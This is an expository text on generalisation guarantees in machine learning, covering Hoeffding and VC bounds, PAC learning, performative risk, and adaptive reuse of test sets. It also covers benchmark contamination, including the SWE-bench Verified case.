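The first step uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. The second step turns the average of a product into a product of averages, which is correct if the examples are independent. The third step holds because each $\xi_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $R(h)$. Choosing $s=4\varepsilon$ minimises the right-hand side, giving $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The factor of 2 in Hoeffding's inequality covers deviations in the other direction.

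If the bank accepts a failure probability of $\delta$, the margin is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta=5\%$, the margin is 0.014. So if the reader misreads 3% of the test digits, the bank can be 95% confident that the reader's risk is below 4.4%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of $D$ or on how the reader works internally.

The inequality requires three conditions. First, the examples must be independent. If the 10,000 digits come from 100 customers, 100 digits each, the inequality applies only to the 100 customers' separate error rates, and the margin widens to 0.136. Second, the expected value of $\xi_i$ must equal $R(h)$, so the test digits must come from the same $D$ as the cheques the bank will read later. Third, $h$ must be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. The company's reader meets this condition, but a classifier the bank trains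 on those 10,000 digits does not.

### A finite list of candidates

An example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a million "classifiers" choose between two classes by tossing a coin, so each has a risk of 50%. On 10,000 examples, most get about half wrong, but the luckiest will typically get only about 47.6% wrong. An analyst who picks that one and applies Hoeffding's inequality will wrongly conclude that its risk is at most 49%.

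The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $M$ candidates, each has a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ of showing a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more, so the probability that any of them does is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The margin becomes

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

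For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 0.030. The luckiest coin-tosser had a gap of 0.024, so the bound isn't very loose here. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends on $M$ only through its logarithm. With about 47,000 examples, the bank could search a million candidates and still have a margin of 0.014.

The result is uniform convergence, meaning that with high probability all the gaps are small at once. It no longer matters how the algorithm chooses, since the bound covers whichever candidate it returns. Uniform convergence also shows that empirical risk minimisation makes a good choice. Let $\hat h$ be the candidate with the fewest errors on the sample, $h^*$ the one with the lowest risk, and $g$ the margin. Then

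$$R(\hat h)\le R_S(\hat h)+g\le R_S(h^*)+g\le R(h^*)+2g$$

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the algorithm's choice is at most 0.06 worse than the best one available.

The union bound works however the candidates resemble each other, and it makes no further demands on the sample. It does require the list to exist before the data do. If an analyst studies the errors and then invents a new candidate, $M$ has to include everything that she might have invented after seeing other data. (The same goes for a test set that she consults more than once.)

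### Infinite families and the VC dimension

Most families of classifiers are infinite. The threshold that separated 1s from 7s by the length of the top stroke, for example, can lie anywhere on a line, so $\ln M$ is infinite and the bound is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) avoid this problem in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They start from Bernoulli's theorem, that the frequency of one event converges to its probability as the sample grows, and ask when this convergence is uniform over a whole class of events observed in the same sample. In pattern recognition, each event is a particular classifier making a mistake.

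The proof, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain it, uses a hypothetical second sample of $n$ examples from the same $D$, called the ghost sample. If a classifier's empirical risk on the real sample is far from its true risk, it is probably also far from its empirical risk on the ghost sample, so it is enough to compare the two samples. This comparison involves only $2n$ points, and classifiers that agree on all of them count as one. With 10,000 real and 10,000 ghost examples, a threshold can label the points in at most 20,001 of the $2^{20{,}000}$ conceivable ways. For each of these labellings, the gap between the two samples is probably small, because swapping a real example with a ghost example leaves all probabilities unchanged. The union bound then limits the probability that the gap is large for any of the 20,001.

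The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how fast the number of labellings grows. A family shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set that it shatters. For thresholds that always put the 7s on the longer side, the VC dimension is 1. Given two strokes, no such threshold can call the shorter one a 7 and the longer one a 1. For linear rules in $d$ features it is $d+1$. If the VC dimension is $v$, the family can label $n\ge v$ points in at most $(en/v)^v$ ways, which grows far more slowly than $2^n$. In Vapnik's version of the resulting bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the family satisfies

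$$R(h)\le R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{v\,(\ln(2n/v)+1)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The collection of Dutch numerals in Jain and colleagues' review came with descriptions of 6 and 240 features, as well as the 1,440 raw pixels. For a linear rule that separates two classes after training on 10,000 examples, the guarantee's margin would be 0.08 with 6 features, 0.36 with 240 and 0.72 with the raw pixels, so only the guarantee for 6 features would be of much use to a bank.

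Von Luxburg and Schölkopf also state a converse, that empirical risk minimisation approaches the best risk in the family for every possible $D$ if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The classifier that memorises its training images shows why the dimension must be finite. It belongs to the family of all possible functions, which shatters any set of points, so its perfect fit to the sample is no evidence of how well it will classify other images. The VC dimension depends only on the family. The abstract of the 1971 paper separates sufficient conditions of this kind from the necessary and sufficient conditions, which depend on the probability law. A bound that holds for every $D$ has to allow for the worst $D$, which is one reason the margins are so wide.

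Vapnik used the bound more to design learning methods than to calculate error rates. His principle of structural risk minimisation arranges families in order of increasing VC dimension and picks the one with the lowest sum of empirical risk and margin. On postal codes, with 9,709 training digits and 2,007 test digits, a network trained by plain empirical risk minimisation had an error rate of 5.1%. Two methods based on his principle reached 4.1% and 3.95%, and a version that fits a separate rule around each digit reached 3.3%. People have an error rate of about 2.5% on the task. All these figures come from counting mistakes on test digits, and the difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is three digits.

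### Learnability: PAC and agnostic PAC

In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated learning as a problem of computation and proposed a criterion now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the modern wording, a family $H$ is PAC-learnable if there are an algorithm and a sample size $n(\varepsilon,\delta)$ that work for every distribution of feature vectors and every labelling rule in $H$. Given $n(\varepsilon,\delta)$ independent examples, the algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier with risk at most $\varepsilon$. "Probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$. Valiant also required the algorithm to finish in reasonable time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) mainly surveys which families can be learned efficiently in this sense, and covers variants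 with and without errors in the labels.

Valiant's original setting has no noise, since some rule in $H$ gets every label right. The agnostic version drops that requirement. It allows any distribution $D$ over pairs of feature vectors and labels, and asks only that the algorithm come close to the best classifier in the family:

$$\Pr\Big[R(h_S)-\min_{h\in H}R(h)\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

where $h_S$ is the classifier that the algorithm returns for sample $S$.

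Agnostic learning, which doesn't assume that any rule is perfect, needs a lot more data. If some rule in a list of $M$ is perfect, the algorithm can discard every candidate that makes a mistake. A candidate with risk above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so $n\ge\ln(M/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. For a million candidates, $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\delta=5\%$, this gives 561 examples. Without a perfect rule, the earlier argument with $2g=0.03$ requires about 39,000.

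Both definitions require the algorithm to cope with every distribution, but whichever one it faces both supplies the examples and judges the result.

### When the data depend on the classifier

The uniform convergence bound covers every candidate classifier at once, so it still holds when the algorithm uses the data to choose one. For each $h$, the theorem bounds the risk on $D$, the distribution that the sample came from. If the source responds to the deployed classifier, the bank's error rate will be the risk on $D(h)$, known as the performative risk and written $R_{D(h)}(h)$. The theorem remains true in that case, but it does not bound the performative risk.

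The proof doesn't work with $D(h)$ in place of $D$. The ghost sample stands for future cases, so each candidate $h$ would need its own ghost sample, drawn from $D(h)$. Swapping a real example with a ghost example would then change the probabilities, so the comparison between the two samples would fail.

There is nevertheless a simple way to relate the two risks. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event:

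$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D')=\sup_A\,|D(A)-D'(A)|$$

"Classifier $h$ makes a mistake" is one such event. Its probability is $R(h)$ under $D$ and $R_{D(h)}(h)$ under $D(h)$, so the two can differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(D,D(h))$. Adding this to the union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ on the list,

$$R_{D(h)}(h)\le R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}+\mathrm{TV}(D,D(h))$$

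If deploying $h$ changes only 10% of cases, no event's probability can change by more than 0.10, so the last term is at most 0.10. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 0.030 + 0.10. A hundred million examples would reduce the first term to 0.0003 but leave the second at 0.10.

The extra term is a worst case, reached when $h$ classified every case that changes correctly before the change and misclassifies all of them afterwards. The lender's savings-account rule comes fairly close. Half of the applicants opened an account, so the distance is 0.50, and the error rate rose by 0.30. The rise was less than 0.50 because some of those applicants repaid their loans, and the rule had misclassified them until they opened an account. When people adapt in ways that lower the error rate, the term is needlessly pessimistic.

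The guarantee on the choice between candidates also weakens. Let $\tau$ be the largest distance for any candidate. The chain of inequalities for empirical risk minimisation now gives a performative risk within $2(g+\tau)$ of the best possible. With $g=0.030$ and $\tau=0.10$, this margin is 0.26, so the algorithm may pick a candidate that does much worse in use than one it rejected.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derive bounds with a similar extra term and evaluate one on German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 changed in at least one feature within 14 days. For a model retrained on the changed records and then judged on the original population, the permitted gap was about 0.01 for sampling plus 0.29 for the response. Both figures are in units of logistic loss, a penalty on predicted probabilities, so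 they aren't comparable with error rates. Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, because the records don't include any predictions made at the time. As the sample grows, the response term shrinks to zero only if the share of people who react does too.

Work on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one distribution is applied to another, has long used bounds that contain a distance between the two. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, point out that this work treats the second distribution as fixed, so a learner can collect some examples from it. With a responsive source, the second distribution is determined only once a classifier is chosen. They also note that PAC learning is impossible if $D(h)$ can be arbitrary. To quantify $\mathrm{TV}(D,D(h))$ before deployment, an analyst therefore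 has to assume something about how the source behaves.

### Does the proof need random noise?

None of the steps above involves noise. A defender of the classical model could argue that Biggio's second assumption is unnecessary, because agnostic theory allows any distribution, including a noisy one.

Suppose the scanner and the clerk turn each correct pair $z$ into a recorded pair $\tilde z$ by a fixed law $q$. The recorded pairs then have a distribution $\tilde D$. If errors in different examples are independent, the recorded pairs are an i.i.d. sample from $\tilde D$. Hoeffding's inequality, the union bound and the VC bound therefore apply to $\tilde D$ as they did to $D$, and applying them doesn't require knowing $q$ or the amount of noise. The guarantee now concerns $\tilde D$, so it limits how often the classifier will disagree with recorded labels on recorded feature vectors.

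For scanner noise this is often what the bank wants. Future cheques will pick up the same dust from the same scanner, so the bank needs to know the risk on noisy images. If it tested its classifier on clean scans and then used it with a noisy scanner, the test would underestimate the risk. In the worked example with stroke lengths, the error rate would be 15.9% in the clean test and 24.0% with the noisy scanner, even though the noise is random.

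With labels, the bank cares about the digit that the customer meant, whereas $\tilde D$ contains the digit that the clerk typed. If there are two classes and every label is wrong with the same probability $\rho$, independently of everything else, the risk on recorded labels is

$$\tilde R(h)=\rho+(1-2\rho)R(h)$$

For $\rho=5\%$, a classifier that is wrong 3% of the time will appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time. But as long as $\rho$ is below one half, a classifier with a lower $\tilde R$ also has a lower $R$, so minimising errors on the recorded labels is still the right strategy.

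Label noise can also follow a fixed law and favour the wrong classifier. Suppose 3% of all digits are sevens with a crossbar, and the clerk types "1" for two thirds of them, at random. A classifier that reads crossed sevens correctly disagrees with the recorded label on 2% of all digits, while one that reads them as ones disagrees on only 1%. With enough data, empirical risk minimisation will choose the second classifier, which is wrong about every crossed seven. The guarantee for $\tilde D$ still holds, whether the clerk is malicious or badly trained, because the law is fixed in either case.

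The absorption argument fails if the errors depend on the rest of the sample or on the classifier. The vandal who marked 200 of the bank's crossed sevens as ones chose them by looking at the whole finished collection, so the recorded examples are not independent draws from any single $\tilde D$. The bank can still get a cruder bound by adding 0.02 to the bound for the correct labels, because changing 200 of 10,000 examples changes every classifier's empirical risk by at most 0.02. The vandal's changes cause the full 0.02 difference for the classifier that reads all crossed sevens as ones, which has an error rate of 1% according to the falsified labels but actually 3%.

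A spammer who disguises words in her messages to get past the filter changes the data after training. The distribution of recorded feature vectors then depends on $h$, and the total variation term covers her changes.

So the proof contains no separate assumption about noise. It requires independent draws from one distribution that is the same for every classifier. Random noise does not violate these requirements if it affects the training examples and the later cases in the same way. Deliberate errors can violate independence, the common distribution or neutrality, depending on what the person making them can see and when she acts. The following table shows where each assumption enters the proof.

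| Step of the proof | What it assumes | What breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding's inequality for one classifier | Independent examples | Many digits from the same writer; a vandal who falsifies labels after seeing the whole sample |
| | Examples and later cases from the same $D$ | Training on clerks' digits and reading customers' cheques |
| | Classifier fixed before the sample | Training and testing on the same data |
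| Union bound | List of candidates fixed before the sample | Adding candidates after studying the errors |
| Ghost sample and VC dimension | Second sample from the same $D$; finite VC dimension | Drift over time; a family that can memorise any sample |
| From risk on $D$ to error rate in use | $D(h)=D$ | Loan applicants who adapt to the rule; spammers |
| From recorded labels to true labels | Errors that don't favour a wrong answer | A clerk who mistypes most crossed sevens |

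### Large neural networks

In Vapnik's bound, the margin exceeds 1 once the VC dimension is more than about 37% of the number of examples. The bound is then vacuous, because no error rate can be higher than 1. The networks that have dominated image recognition since the 2010s usually have more adjustable weights than training examples, and their VC dimension is too large for the bound to be informative.

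In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made it harder to believe that the VC dimension was just the wrong measure. For their paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced the labels of a standard set of training images with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, which is possible only by memorising. When trained on the true labels, networks of the same kind classified most new images correctly.

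This result also makes bounds based on a finer measure, the Rademacher complexity, uninformative. The Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best classifier in a family can match labels decided by coin tosses. Unlike the VC dimension, it takes the distribution of the data into account. If a family can fit random labels perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum and the bound based on it exceeds 1. Any bound that covers the whole family has to cover the members that merely memorise. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention the usual objection that natural learning algorithms don't tend to pick the worst function available.

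Several recent bounds avoid the problem by treating the candidates unequally. Nothing in the union bound requires every candidate to have the same share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Suppose that someone fixes a code for writing down classifiers before seeing the data, and gives a classifier whose description takes $C$ bits the share $\delta\cdot2^{-C}$. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most $\delta$, and the margin for that classifier is

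$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 450,000 examples, a classifier that takes 6,000 bits to describe has a margin of 0.07. A network with four billion weights of 16 bits each would have a margin of about 220, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A useful bound therefore requires a network with a short description.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtain a non-vacuous bound by starting from a finished language model with four billion weights and counting only the description of the changes made by further training. They first train a larger set of changes, then use it to train a version with very few adjustable numbers, and round those numbers to five levels. The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, all with answers that a program can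 check. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy; it was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The proof assumes that the original model was fixed before the sample was drawn, which would be false if its makers had already trained it on the same questions.

A non-vacuous bound can be only slightly lower than the loss from guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with the number of internal features that a model uses, around 10,000 instead of a billion. For the small language model GPT-2, the average loss in predicting the next piece of text was 7.37 bits and the bound was 14.84, while uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62. With 32,000 examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 and was vacuous.

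The bound can be vacuous even when the candidates are short pieces of text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) is about choosing a prompt, the written instruction a user gives to a language model. There are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. With 100 examples, the ordinary union bound gives a margin just over 1. The remedy is again to give the more plausible candidates a larger share of $\delta$.

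All of this concerns the size of the margin. The assumption of a neutral source has not changed since 1971, and Zhu and colleagues still assume that the training prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also have to make the model's own randomness neutral. A language model chooses each word partly by chance, with odds that depend on its weights, so the distribution of its answers changes with the classifier. They therefore rewrite the process so that the chance comes from noise with a fixed distribution and the model only determines how the noise becomes text. They have no similar method for the prompts. They state that their bounds hold only if deployment matches training, and they exclude environments that shift between the two. They offer a separate bound for a different target distribution, but it requires labelled examples from that distribution. If users' questions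 change in response to the model, those examples become available only after its release.

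## Test sets that are used more than once

Few engineers calculate uniform convergence bounds for their classifiers. They report the error rate on a test set instead. If the engineer chooses the classifier before looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier bounds how far this error rate is likely to be from the true one. The bound is the same for a simple threshold as for a network with a billion weights.

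### Design data and test data

The practice goes back to a set of handwritten characters stored on punched cards. Hardt and Recht describe how Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky designed a scanner at Bell Labs in 1959 and used it to record 1,800 characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers. They then reported that they couldn't reproduce the results of a method by Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe asked for the cards, used 40 writers for training and the other 10 for testing, and got an error rate of about 60%. This may have been the first use of separate training and test sets. Chow, whose 50 sets of characters were the same data, tested a competing method with the same split and got an error rate of 41.7%.

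Highleyman (1962) studied the procedure itself in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*. He used different samples to design a machine and to test it, and asked how well the error rate on the test sample estimates the machine's true error rate. He also worked out how to divide a fixed number of examples between design and testing. He concluded that the test sample should never be smaller than the design sample and should sometimes be much larger. Most researchers have ignored this advice. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues released in the 1990s, originally had a test set as large as its training set of 60,000, but a version with only 10,000 test digits became standard.

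Shared test sets, now called benchmarks, have since become the main way of comparing methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows the phrase "iron rule" for the convention that a new algorithm has to beat the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. Under that convention, researchers use the same test examples repeatedly. Hardt and Recht quote a textbook's advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, and point out that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

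### Why repeated use matters

Suppose an engineer at the bank tests a digit reader, changes it based on its score, and tests it again on the same 10,000 digits. The customers write as they always have, so the source is neutral, and the test digits are still an i.i.d. sample from $D$. But the changed reader depends on that sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score.

For 1,000 readers written down in advance, the union bound would give a margin of 0.023. If she designs each reader after seeing the earlier scores, the bound must also cover every reader she might have designed if those scores had been different. Researchers call this kind of dependence adaptivity, and statisticians also know it from other settings. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of Freedman's paradox, in which a researcher picks the variables that look related to an outcome,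 fits a linear model to the same data, and calculates a significance level without accounting for the selection.

### A majority vote of coin-tossers

The boosting attack, as Blum and Hardt (2015) call it in *The Ladder*, is a standard demonstration of how much harm adaptivity can do. The labels are coin tosses, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. An analyst who doesn't know the $n$ test labels submits $k$ classifiers that also answer at random, and learns the score of each. She keeps those that scored above 50% and submits their majority vote.

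Take $n=10{,}000$ and $k=1{,}000$. The score of a random classifier has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. About 500 of the classifiers score above 50%, and those have an average score of 50.4%. On any one test digit, then, an average of 252 of the 500 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of about 11. The majority is right if more than 250 are correct, which has a probability of 57.1%. The selection gives each voter a tiny advantage on these particular digits, and the vote adds the advantages up. In general the expected score is about

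$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac12+0.225\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second form is accurate while $k$ is much smaller than $n$. On new digits the same vote is right half of the time.

| Random classifiers submitted | Typical score of the luckiest one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
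| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

The luckiest single classifier stays within the union bound because the analyst could have listed all the random classifiers in advance, but the majority vote does not. After 1,000 answers of "above half" or "not above half", she could have ended up with any of $2^{1000}$ votes, and a union bound over that many candidates has a margin of 0.19. Hardt and Recht prove more generally that the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log(n+1)/n}$ after $k$ exact scores on $n$ examples. Each score has $n+1$ possible values, so $k$ scores can lead an analyst to at most about $(n+1)^k$ classifiers. The majority vote nearly reaches this limit, so the bound cannot be improved much. Adaptivity can therefore make the gap grow with $\sqrt{k}$ rather than $\sqrt{\log k}$.

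### Releasing less information

The analyst needs the scores to build her vote, so an organiser can protect the test set by revealing less. Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a rule for running the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the organiser announces its score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise he repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that she hasn't improved enough.

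The proof counts possible histories. The error rate can fall by $\eta$ at most $1/\eta$ times, so nearly all the answers are repetitions, and a short list of the rounds in which a new score was announced, with those scores, describes everything a participant saw. With steps of 5 percentage points and 10,000 submissions, this list takes fewer than 400 bits. For 10,000 test examples, a union bound over all such histories gives a margin of about 0.12, plus up to 0.05 for the step. If the organiser announced every score exactly, the same calculation would give a margin above 1. Blum and Hardt show that with a suitable step the error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whatever the participants do.

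They also tried a version that sets the step automatically, at roughly one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the usual leaderboard of the competition platform Kaggle, which showed scores to five decimal places, greatly overstated the accuracy of the vote. The Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among $k$ random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, so honest participants would have lost little.

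The Ladder reports only the best result so far. To answer questions about any classifier, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It compares a classifier's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst could have calculated herself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

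Suppose the analyst with the random classifiers uses Thresholdout, with 10,000 training examples and a threshold of 4 percentage points. Each random classifier scores close to 50% on both sets, so Thresholdout returns only training scores. Her majority vote therefore fits the training labels, scoring 57% on the training set but about 50% on the holdout set. This difference exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout returns a score close to 50%.

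The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's record can affect what a database reveals. If the budget is $B$ and the noise has scale $\sigma$, replacing one of $n$ holdout examples changes the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most $e^{2B/(\sigma n)}$. With 10,000 examples, noise of 0.02 and a budget of 10, this factor is 1.105. Because the answers depend so little on each example, the analyst can't learn much from them about the peculiarities of the sample, and a classifier she builds from them can't fit those peculiarities closely. The method's weak point is its budget, since according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false hypotheses it can handle grows only as the square of the number of holdout examples. Any method that answers every question must have some limit. Blum and Hardt report that, under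 a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on many more than $n^2$ adaptive questions.

### How much damage researchers have done

Most benchmarks have no such protection. To find out how much that matters, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they report that the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 4% to 10% on the new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extends the work to ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and reports drops of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

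The results suggest that reuse was not the main cause of this drop, even though the theory predicts such damage. If it were, the newest classifiers should have suffered most, because their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set. Improvements on the old images should also have brought ever smaller improvements on the new ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the classifiers kept almost exactly the same order. Recht and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are sensitive to minute differences in how people collect images. On this reading, the i.i.d. assumption failed because the new images came from a slightly different $D$.

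A rebuilt test set can't fully separate the two explanations, since a change in the data might hide some overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found a cleaner comparison in Kaggle's records. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, used for the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, used to determine the winner. Participants don't know which examples are in which part. When the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so a public score systematically higher than the private score points to overfitting.

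Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was mostly between −2 and +2 percentage points, spread evenly around zero. Five competitions had larger differences. One had a non-random split, and the others had small or effectively small test sets, including one with recordings from only seven people. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions, the difference was never much above one percentage point.

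One of those four, about recognising spoken commands, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples. If a single analyst had used that many random submissions to attack 3,171 two-class labels, her majority vote would have scored about 94%. The actual top submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public part. Some overfitting did occur elsewhere. In most of the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues tested closely, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance alone would produce, but too small to matter much. They suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples based on these results.

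Part of the reason is that real participants were not attacking the test set. They try to recognise what is in the images, which the coin-tossers ignore. Hardt and Recht add two explanations. First, classifiers resemble one another and fail on mostly the same examples, so thousands of submissions contain far fewer than thousands of distinct candidates. Second, this similarity makes rankings more reliable than scores. If two classifiers with accuracies of 95% and 96% made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on 8.6% of examples. With 10,000 test examples, the difference between their scores would then have a standard error of 0.29 percentage points. If exactly one is right on only 2% of examples, the standard error is 0.14 points.

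The other explanation is that researchers mostly care whether they have beaten the previous best result. If they ignore every score that isn't a clear improvement, they are unknowingly running the Ladder. Hardt and Recht don't claim that this accounts for everything. Kaggle is also a favourable case, because a participant who overfits to the public part loses places in the final ranking, while someone who publishes a result on a public benchmark usually faces no second test.

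### When the answers are in the training data

In all of this evidence, training data and test data stay separate, and test labels leak one score at a time. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, which introduces a book by Moritz Hardt, sums up the traditional rule for the training set as "anything goes". Developers now train language models on text from much of the public internet, which can include the benchmarks and their answers, a problem called contamination.

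A contaminated model may partly resemble the classifier that stores every training image with its label. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right. Its score is $c+(1-c)a$. With $c=20\%$ and $a=60\%$, the score is 68% rather than 60%. A larger test set from the same websites won't reduce this gap if the model has memorised the same share of it, whereas the gap from the majority vote shrinks as $n$ grows.

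The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is a bug report that a programmer has since resolved. A model receives the report and the old code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, then stopped reporting scores on it.

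OpenAI's engineers looked at 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, such as tests that require a function name the task never mentions. Those 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Because the 138 were the hard cases, the share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably much lower. If the 82 are impossible to solve honestly, no model can honestly score above about 84%.

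Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which matches the published release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every task, over 15 turns each. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number.

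This is strong evidence that contamination exists, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks. The questioner also knew the answers and might have revealed some of them, although another model checked for this in the worst cases. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

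*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a way to measure the effect. Researchers write a new set of questions, a "retro-holdout", that could have been a random part of the original benchmark but has never been public. Before comparing scores, they check that the two sets are statistically alike. One check is a permutation test, in which they pool all the questions, split them at random many times, and see whether the real split looks unusual among the random ones. If the sets pass these checks and a model still does better on the public questions by more than chance would explain, the paper attributes the difference to exposure to the public data.

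The conclusion depends on the quality of the checks. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on Recht and colleagues' new photographs without any sign that reuse was to blame, so the effect of a small difference between the old and new questions themselves can easily look like contamination. Small test sets also make inflated scores hard to detect. With 500 old and 500 new questions and an accuracy of around 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so an inflation of 3 or 4 points would be hard to tell from chance.

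OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. A fresh set of 500 such tasks restores the condition for Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of 0.06 for the first model tested on it. Privacy also keeps the answers out of the training data, unless someone leaks them. But developers who see their scores and test again are in the same position as the Kaggle participants, and their test set is much smaller than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues advise.

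## When the data respond to the classifier

If people act on a classifier's predictions, the cases that arrive after deployment may differ from the test cases, so even a private test set can give the wrong error rate.

In a group of patients with the same symptoms, 40% get worse within a year. A clinic wants a classifier that tells each of them either "progression" or "no progression". In records from before anyone received predictions, "no progression" is the better answer for this group, because it is wrong for 40% of the patients and "progression" is wrong for 60%. But suppose that patients who hear "progression" are under stress, sleep badly and skip their exercises, and that 70% of them get worse as a result, while the rate stays at 40% among patients who hear "no progression".

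| Prediction for the whole group | Error on old records | Patients who get worse | Error in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No progression" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| "Progression" | 60% | 70% | 30% |

In use, "progression" is the more accurate prediction. Out of 1,000 patients, it also makes 300 ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Stability and optimality

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formulated this problem in general terms and called it performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the field that grew from it. In the basic form of the problem, $D(h)$ depends only on the currently deployed classifier $h$, so deploying the same classifier again always produces the same distribution.

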